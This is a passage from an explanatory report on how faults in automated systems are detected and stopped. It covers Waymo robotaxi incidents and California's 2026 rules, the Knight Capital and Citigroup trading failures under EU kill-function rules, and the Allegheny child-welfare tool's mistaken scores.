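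Waymo can hire more assistants, help them answer faster or make the cars request help less often. In this example, doubling the staff to 140 would still leave it ten short. If the software could resolve just over half of the 300 questions without help, the existing 70 assistants would be enough. An update that achieved this would therefore do more than doubling the staff, but it would also remove a human check at junctions where the software is uncertain.

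A small pool of remote assistants is enough on ordinary days because cars run into problems at different times. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have been falling and that it adjusts its staffing accordingly. That approach suits average demand, but a blackout or an earthquake gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car stuck behind another robotaxi doesn't help until the one in front moves. Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also raised the possibility that the outage had disrupted wireless links or that the cars had rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests.

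Smith also objects to where the cars waited. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. Containment requires a robotaxi to have both the ability to stop and a safe place to do so.

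### A wrong answer in front of a school bus

Three weeks after the blackout, a remote assistant gave a prompt but wrong answer, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

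An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

All seven companies that Markey questioned had assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, for instance, wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It raises the possibility that the assistant had no American driving licence or that a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. An outdated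 picture seems an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still and the bus's stop arms were out before the question and after the answer.

A more likely explanation is that the car had less basis for checking this kind of answer. It can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist, but it requests help interpreting a scene when its software can't do so confidently, so it may have no good evidence against the assistant's answer. Waymo's engineers could prevent this particular error by programming the cars to stay put whenever their cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. Retraining the assistant in Michigan would help only with that assistant's future answers.

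Waymo's engineers had already repaired a different school-bus fault, caused by an earlier software release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's chronology. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. The fix reached the last of the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks after that incident. During those weeks, Waymo's cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour.

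A release in September spread a new fault across the fleet, and another in November removed it fleet-wide. But cars still passed school buses despite the fix and the remote assistants. Besides the January case, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in Austin on 25 March 2026.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's legislature had already responded to complaints from San Francisco's public-safety officials with AB 1777, a 2024 law on how robotaxi companies must deal with emergency services. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, built the law into new regulations that it adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the Assembly committee's paper explain the main duties:

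- Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link at the car. The person who answers has to know the car's situation. The phone-line rule took effect on 1 July 2026.
- Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter.
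- First responders must have access to a car's manual override system, with instructions for immobilising the car and for driving or removing it.
- Remote assistants need a valid driving licence, training and certification for the job. They must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop, and to follow first responders' instructions.
- Companies must report immobilised cars, including how long each one stood in the road, what staff tried before someone moved it by hand, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped together.

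The rule on immobilising cars lets remote assistants stop a car, whereas Waymo had described their role in February as giving advice that the software could reject. Because the assistants don't monitor the cars, they will most likely hear about a problem when a police officer or firefighter phones them. The 30-second rule is therefore important for containing the problem as well as for courtesy.

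The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. Markey objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for knowing American road rules. He plans a federal bill on where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials but not to requests that cars send to remote assistants. In another blackout, Waymo could answer every dispatcher on time and still leave its cars waiting at junctions. The reporting rule has a similar gap, because it covers only cars that cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives them. Most of the 1,593 stops in December apparently ended when the car drove on by itself, so Waymo would have to report the cars that people retrieved but few of the others. The reports will still help the DMV, which previously learned of immobilised cars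 only from social media and the news.

Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The Assembly committee points out that the rules set no penalty for the violation and that police have no clear way to check whether the company has forwarded the notice.

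The regulations also expanded the DMV's own powers. Under its earlier rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In 2023, when cars from Waymo's rival Cruise were blocking emergency crews, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Since April 2026 it has been able to limit a fleet's size, where and how fast its cars drive, and the weather they drive in. To have a limit lifted, a company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

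### Whose job it is to move the car

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, San Francisco officials told the city's supervisors that removing robotaxis was not the city's responsibility and that first responders should stay focused on emergencies. Waymo's representatives accepted this, apologised over the blackout and agreed that the company relied too heavily on first responders. They said Waymo had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

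They would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff Waymo had for each car or when it would have more capacity. Waymo had similarly told Markey that its staffing ratios and request rates were trade secrets. Without these numbers, the city can't do even a simple calculation, like the one for the queue, to work out how large a surge the company could handle.

Letting the city's crews move the cars is faster, because a firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a robotaxi can reach it sooner than anyone from Waymo. The company says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders around the world to deal with its vehicles. But each minute crews spend on a car is taken from the emergency response, and Waymo does not bear that loss. Smith describes first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation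 of automated vehicles. The new override rule helps firefighters, but it could also tempt companies to employ fewer retrieval crews.

Remote driving, as at Tesla, would move some of this work back to the company. It would help little when operators are overloaded, because steering a car out of a junction takes an operator longer than answering a question. It also depends more on the connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

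### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistants could do little about Waymo's most persistent fault of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents. On two days in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

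Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had already entered a zone.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the company's total as eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions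 or injuries.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It found that the incursions had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway service in every other market too, its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars continued to serve city streets. By 21 November Waymo had issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

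The table also includes a recall over flooded roads, for which NHTSA recorded a temporary remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

| Problem | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cars drive on while a school bus is loading, autumn 2025 | None in Waymo's chronology before the fix | Software on all cars 8 weeks after the first known incident |
| Cars wait for answers at dark signals, December 2025 | Service suspended the same evening | Fleet-wide update announced 3 days later |
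| Cars drive into standing water, spring 2026 | Tighter weather limits and new maps | Still in development at the time of the recall |
| Cars enter closed freeway lanes, May 2026 | Freeway limits within a day | Software on all cars after 6 weeks, but incidents resumed in October |
| Cars enter closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | State ban, then a nationwide freeway pause | None by 30 November |

In the blackout, the software detected uncertainty and sent requests to remote assistants, so more assistants or quicker answers would have reduced the harm. In the other cases, the cars kept going without sending a request, so remote assistants had nothing to answer. A construction worker could wave one car away, but that didn't change the software that the next car also ran. Only a change to the whole fleet could fix these faults.

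Waymo contained the problem centrally much faster than it repaired it. It could take its cars off freeways within a day of the May incidents, without knowing why they had happened, and still run them on city streets. The repair took six weeks and did not last. Engineers can therefore often get a repair wrong even when they have the logs, the authority to act and ownership of every car. A regulator that lifts a restriction as soon as new software is ready risks a repeat of what happened in June, so the DMV's demand for data from the company is a reasonable precaution.

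The second November recall concerned Waymo cars that stopped for the hand signals of police officers directing traffic but did not always stay stopped. Waymo had already corrected this with a software update when it filed the recall. Before the update, an officer standing in the road could not rely on a raised hand, the most basic way to order a stop, to keep a car in place.

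## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the rules for stopping a runaway system

Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents. When a trading firm's software goes wrong, its staff may have only minutes.

Brokers use automated order routers to carry out their customers' trades. A single exchange may not have enough shares on offer to fill a large order, so the router splits this *parent order* into smaller *child orders* and sends them wherever it finds sellers. It does this very quickly, and nobody approves the individual child orders.

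Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, was ordinary software, not AI, but its failure on 1 August 2012 is useful here because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed it in unusual detail. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what Knight's staff could see, what they tried and how one attempt made things worse. Knight ran the router itself, so its technology staff were the central technical team and could change the code at once.

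### From 212 orders to four million trades

The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program. This left Power Peg unable to stop when a parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

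Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that tells the router which function to run. The flag sent an order into the new programme on servers with the new code, but switched on Power Peg on servers with the old code.

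Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, because Power Peg was no longer counting the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

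In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors also got the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

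### What the staff could see

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent flagged orders for early trading, and from about 8:01 an internal system responded with automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

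A technician could have compared the eight servers at this point, while the fault was still doing little harm, because the 212 orders that later did the damage had not started trading. An hour and a half later, every minute spent investigating cost Knight millions of dollars.

After the market opened, senior staff saw that something was wrong. Their monitoring screen showed a large volume of positions building up in an account that Knight used for several purposes, including trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The screen did not display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. It raised no alarms, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

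The account's limit was $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so if they grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that fast, but software could have if Knight had linked the limit to a control that blocked new orders. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. But Knight had no check that compared orders leaving the router with orders coming in. Such a check could have exposed the fault to someone who had never heard of Power Peg.

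### The fix that spread the fault

Knight had no automatic stop, so it relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

The SEC does not explain why the team rolled back the software, but it was probably because the new code had just gone into use and the trouble had started that morning. A rollback is a standard way to contain a fault, and it had worked for the web engineers who went back to their old backup routine. It failed at Knight because customers' orders still carried the flag, which switched on Power Peg in the old code. The rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight.

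With a correct diagnosis, the team would have done the opposite and either installed the new code on the eighth server or shut that server down. The emails naming Power Peg could have helped, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem. The engineers had access and technical knowledge that a trader would lack, but they had only minutes to work out how a change from 2005, a missed server and a reused flag had together caused the problem. Perrow described this kind of unexpected combination. Developers who rush out a fix for a misbehaving chatbot run a similar risk of misdiagnosing the fault.

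Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. Losses were running at $10 million a minute, so by the rule from the refund example, someone who thought a fault only 10% likely should still have disconnected it unless each minute offline cost more than $1 million. Staff watching billions of dollars of positions pile up had reason to think a fault much more likely than that. Disconnecting would have prevented new trades, though it would not have reversed those already made.

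Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, an engineer would have had to decide on the spot whether to shut down a router that carried at least 1% of US share trading.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to prepare. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a step to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, so it remained exposed to similar faults.

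The SEC brought its case against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the first case under its market access rule, which since 2011 had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

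### The European rules

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out how a firm must watch, limit and stop its trading algorithms. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its own version, known as RTS 6, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains. A router like Knight's would fall under the regulation because it split orders automatically. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts automated order splitting as algorithmic trading but excludes routers that only choose an exchange.

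The main duties are these:

- Under Article 16, two parties monitor trading in real time: the trader in charge of the algorithm, and a risk function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm needs a process for acting on them as soon as possible.
- Article 12 requires a *kill function*, with which the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.
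- Article 14 requires a policy on using the kill function and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year.
- Article 15 requires automatic limits on the price, value, volume and number of orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Articles 5 and 11 cover changes. A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live, and the firm records when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Traders in charge of the algorithm must hear about changes to how the system works.
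- Article 3 requires continuous training. Risk and compliance staff need enough skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms.

Some of these rules would have helped Knight more than others. Reviewing the new code under Article 11 might not have prevented the failure, because a technician missed a server later. The kill function alone would have done little, because the router's orders traded almost immediately, leaving few to cancel. Knight needed to shut down the router itself, ideally through an automatic limit like those in Article 15 or, failing that, a shutdown procedure like the one in Article 14.

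The regulation also separates monitoring from repair. ESMA does not accept a firm's IT department as the independent monitor, because it considers IT staff to lack the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. It does not accept the head of the trading desk either. The people who monitor for trouble therefore need not be the ones who look for its cause. Knight, by contrast, had left both the diagnosis and the response mainly to its technology team.

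### Hard blocks, soft blocks and AI

ESMA's briefing gives national regulators non-binding guidance on what to look for. It distinguishes two kinds of automatic limit. A *hard block* stops an order, and traders cannot override it, even with someone else's consent. To change the limit, a firm has to review the setting with its risk and compliance staff. A *soft block* warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order details, and that repeated warnings also alert the monitoring staff.

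For routers, ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. Power Peg lost this check in 2005. If a firm uses an outside supplier's algorithm, the contract should let the firm suspend it without the supplier's consent. The firm can then contain a fault immediately, even if only the supplier can repair it.

The regulation does not mention AI, so ESMA explains how the rules apply to it. Firms increasingly use neural networks and generative AI to decide when to trade, and older software then turns those decisions into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider this when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change, and says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining.

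ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That may be difficult with a large neural network, particularly within minutes. Knight's engineers misjudged a fault even in conventional code, which they could read line by line. A limit on order value applies however the software arrived at the order, so it works even when no one can explain the decision.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

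When one of its traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading firm already had soft blocks, some hard blocks, two monitoring teams and a way to cancel orders. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees market conduct, and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of large firms, both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

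The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the basket's value, but its data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right apart from the sign.

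At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them. One soft block applied to the basket's total value, but because of the missing data its warning showed only that the system could not find the value. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

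Traders had reason to treat these warnings as routine. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that one of them appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. ESMA later advised making traders retype an order, which might have helped, but a trader could make the same mistake twice.

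The table shows what stopped the 349 orders.

| What stopped them | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion, less what had already traded |

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the remainder was still more than 400 times the amount the trader had meant to sell. The $2 billion hard block on individual orders was far too loose, at about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of whole baskets since 2013, and the same control in London would have cancelled all 349 orders.

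### Who noticed the error

The trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of receiving the first orders. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on leave, and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the error. That desk usually monitored clients' orders. The team had also had a vacancy for a year.

As European share prices fell, clients began calling the covering desk to ask why. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause. Alerts on their own monitoring system linked the orders to a single desk and trader, but the staff did not escalate the alerts.

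A second team monitored for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, received no answer and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had long since cancelled the order. At 9:07 they opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. They expected to see a bet on rising prices worth about $1.1 billion, but saw a bet on falling prices worth $800 million and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, managed to cancel the order at 9:10:30.

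The frontline operator who had made the mistake was also the first to recognise it, about 14 minutes after trading began and 20 minutes before the monitoring team's email. The trader knew what the position should have been and saw the error immediately from the total, while the monitoring teams had to judge from alerts whether a large sale was intentional. But a firm cannot rely on this happening, because the trader found the error partly by luck, while checking something else.

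Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The outcome could have been much worse, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its orders over the day, while Knight's router had nothing comparable to slow it down. In 14 minutes the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received.

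The central repair took 11 days. Citigroup cut the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million on 5 May and added one for whole baskets on 13 May. It also restored an older safeguard that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 5%. Staff had raised that threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 5%, the system would have suspended more of the orders.

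### Who may press the button

In May 2021, a year before the typing error, a runaway router at Citigroup began sending about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade. The exchange noticed first, at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's IT support team sought approval from a trading desk and then cancelled the parent order. By the time they finished, at 2:45, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

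At that rate, the router had been malfunctioning for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed, and each further minute added about 36,000 orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not say how long the approval took, but the IT team evidently had the technical means to stop the order and lacked, or believed it lacked, the authority to do so alone. The EU regulation requires an immediate kill function but lets each firm decide who may use it without asking for approval.

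The cause was a change four months earlier. The business had asked the technology team to switch off some router checks that duplicated checks elsewhere, but a software bug also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders. The risk teams received no warning because the disabled control would have sent it. Once Citigroup's staff knew of the fault, they found the cause and corrected it within two days.

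In the November 2020 incident, traders were better able to help. An IT update had applied a price limit meant for clients' orders to the firm's own trades, and nobody had told the trading desk. A trader noticed that some orders were taking too long, worked out the reason with a colleague and completed the trades after the limit was removed. The loss was small. Telling traders about such changes, as Article 11 requires, would probably have helped them find the cause sooner.

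Traders also changed controls without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders altered the maximum trade size in a pricing system about 985 times, not knowing that the firm's policy required approval. Thirty-one of these changes raised the limit. A limit that traders can raise on their own does not meet ESMA's definition of a hard block.

The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both for weak controls. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined the group's German firm €12.975 million (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German firm had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024).

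Some other trading firms still have similar gaps. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate automatic limits at all of them. But at some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively, and it was unclear who was responsible for the controls. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, so in an emergency staff could lose minutes finding the right person to call.

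## A child-welfare hotline: whether staff correct the right scores

Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click, but a look at the firm's position revealed the mistake within minutes. Staff who override a prediction about a family may never find out whether it was right. Their overrides help only if they mostly override predictions that are wrong. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to check whether staff do this in real decisions.

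### A risk score with missing records

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the county's records on the family and runs the tool, which gives the report a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to *screen in* the report, which means sending an investigator to the family, and a supervisor decides. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse, so staff can choose only for other reports, such as those of neglect or a parent's drug use.

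As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), two statistical models produced the score. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care, and the other estimated the chance of another report to the hotline. Both used records of earlier welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool also marked the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could overrule this.

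In live use, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases could look like a parent with none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but the wrong ones tended to be too low. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the launch, and that the screeners did not know about it. The county itself discovered the fault, according to a re-analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

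Allegheny County's Department of Human Services explains in *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) why such faults were hard to find. The first design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, and kept too few intermediate results for staff to trace a figure back to its source easily. Some scripts searched the county's final tables while the data was still in temporary ones, so they could easily return a zero. The county also had no automatic alert for odd-looking data and relied on analysts to notice it.

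In a survey during the tool's first months, nearly three-quarters of the screeners said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. They told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted the technology staff. But they couldn't tell from a single odd score whether the software had lost a record or the model had made a poor prediction. Someone had to compare inputs across many families to find out.

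### What staff did with the wrong scores

Once the county had corrected the inputs, researchers could see what score each report should have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

Staff paid attention to the tool. After its launch, they screened in 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58% of similar reports before. But if they had simply followed the tool, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike, even when that score was wrong.

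When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Among reports that should have been marked for mandatory screen-in, staff screened in about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

The findings of investigators, who never saw the score, suggest that these were good decisions. Among the families they visited in the 11–15 band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

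Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory mark and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so most mistaken marks still led to an investigation. Below the top band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected scores that were too high. Two likely reasons are that missing a child in danger seems worse than visiting a family unnecessarily, and that overruling the mark required a supervisor's approval.

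Judges in Maryland have made the opposite mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study in which these judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. They tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

### Why they could correct a fault they did not know about

The glitch affected the figures that reached the model but not the records that screeners could open themselves. The screeners had also heard the caller, and they had some time to look things up, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes from the first question to the finished report. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from its file.

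De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared them with senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after. Overall, the newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the wrong scores.

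Distrust may have helped screeners catch wrong scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises an interview study in which screeners knew little about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable and made a game of learning more about it. Other habits made them more likely to miss errors. In the county's survey, more than 60% said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already searched, but others reasoned that the score already drew on the same data. A screener who skips the search for that reason has only the caller's account to compare with the score.

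The glitch turned real counts into zeros, so it mostly affected families with existing records. Because the errors were not random, they did not create a clean experiment. The re-analysis by Fogliato and colleagues covers 23,626 reports from before and after the launch and adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If staff had only corrected for the error, the odds would have been equal. Staff probably had other reasons to worry about the families whose scores were too low, such as a long case file, so the raw comparison may overstate how well they detected errors.

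A "correct" score is only the score the model would have produced with the right inputs, and it can still be a bad prediction. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with what the tool would have done alone, measuring both against the outcomes the tool was designed to predict. In their first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. After the county sent them better data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. They concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

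Their finding about race still held after the correction. Under the tool's scores alone, investigators would have visited 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white ones, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 7.1 points.

### The tool since then

The county replaced the first version of the tool in late 2018, shortly before the glitch ended. The new version predicts only foster care and no longer uses public-benefits data. It also uses the current allegation, as screeners had requested. The county had wanted screeners to weigh the allegation themselves, but agreed because the change gave staff more confidence in the score. As a result, the score and the screener's own impression are now based partly on the same evidence, so each is a weaker check on the other.

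The county also began building automatic alerts for unusual data, and after an episode in late 2017 it started monitoring the screeners' work. Short of staff and facing more calls than usual, the screeners had begun sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the reports they had put aside as probably not serious turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the change, and the county admits it was lucky to notice.

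A second evaluation by Stanford researchers, summarised in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), compared October 2019 to March 2021 with the period before the tool. Investigations became less common for low-risk children and more common for high-risk ones, and fewer investigated children had to leave home. The pandemic and other policy changes may account for some of this. The county still uses the tool, which Allegheny County DHS describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as support for professional judgement.

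Families are less able than staff to correct a score. A parent may be the first person able to recognise a mistaken record, but according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), families and their lawyers may not know the score. In an analysis summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group also criticised the tool for having no way to amend past data.

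The county came to think that its staff overrode too many high scores. They had screened in only about 61% of the reports that the first version marked as mandatory. Many of the reports they screened out involved older children whose problems did not look like abuse to the screeners, but hospital data showed that these children were at higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. So the staff who caught many scores that were too low may also have overridden many that were right.

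### Catching errors and spoiling good outputs

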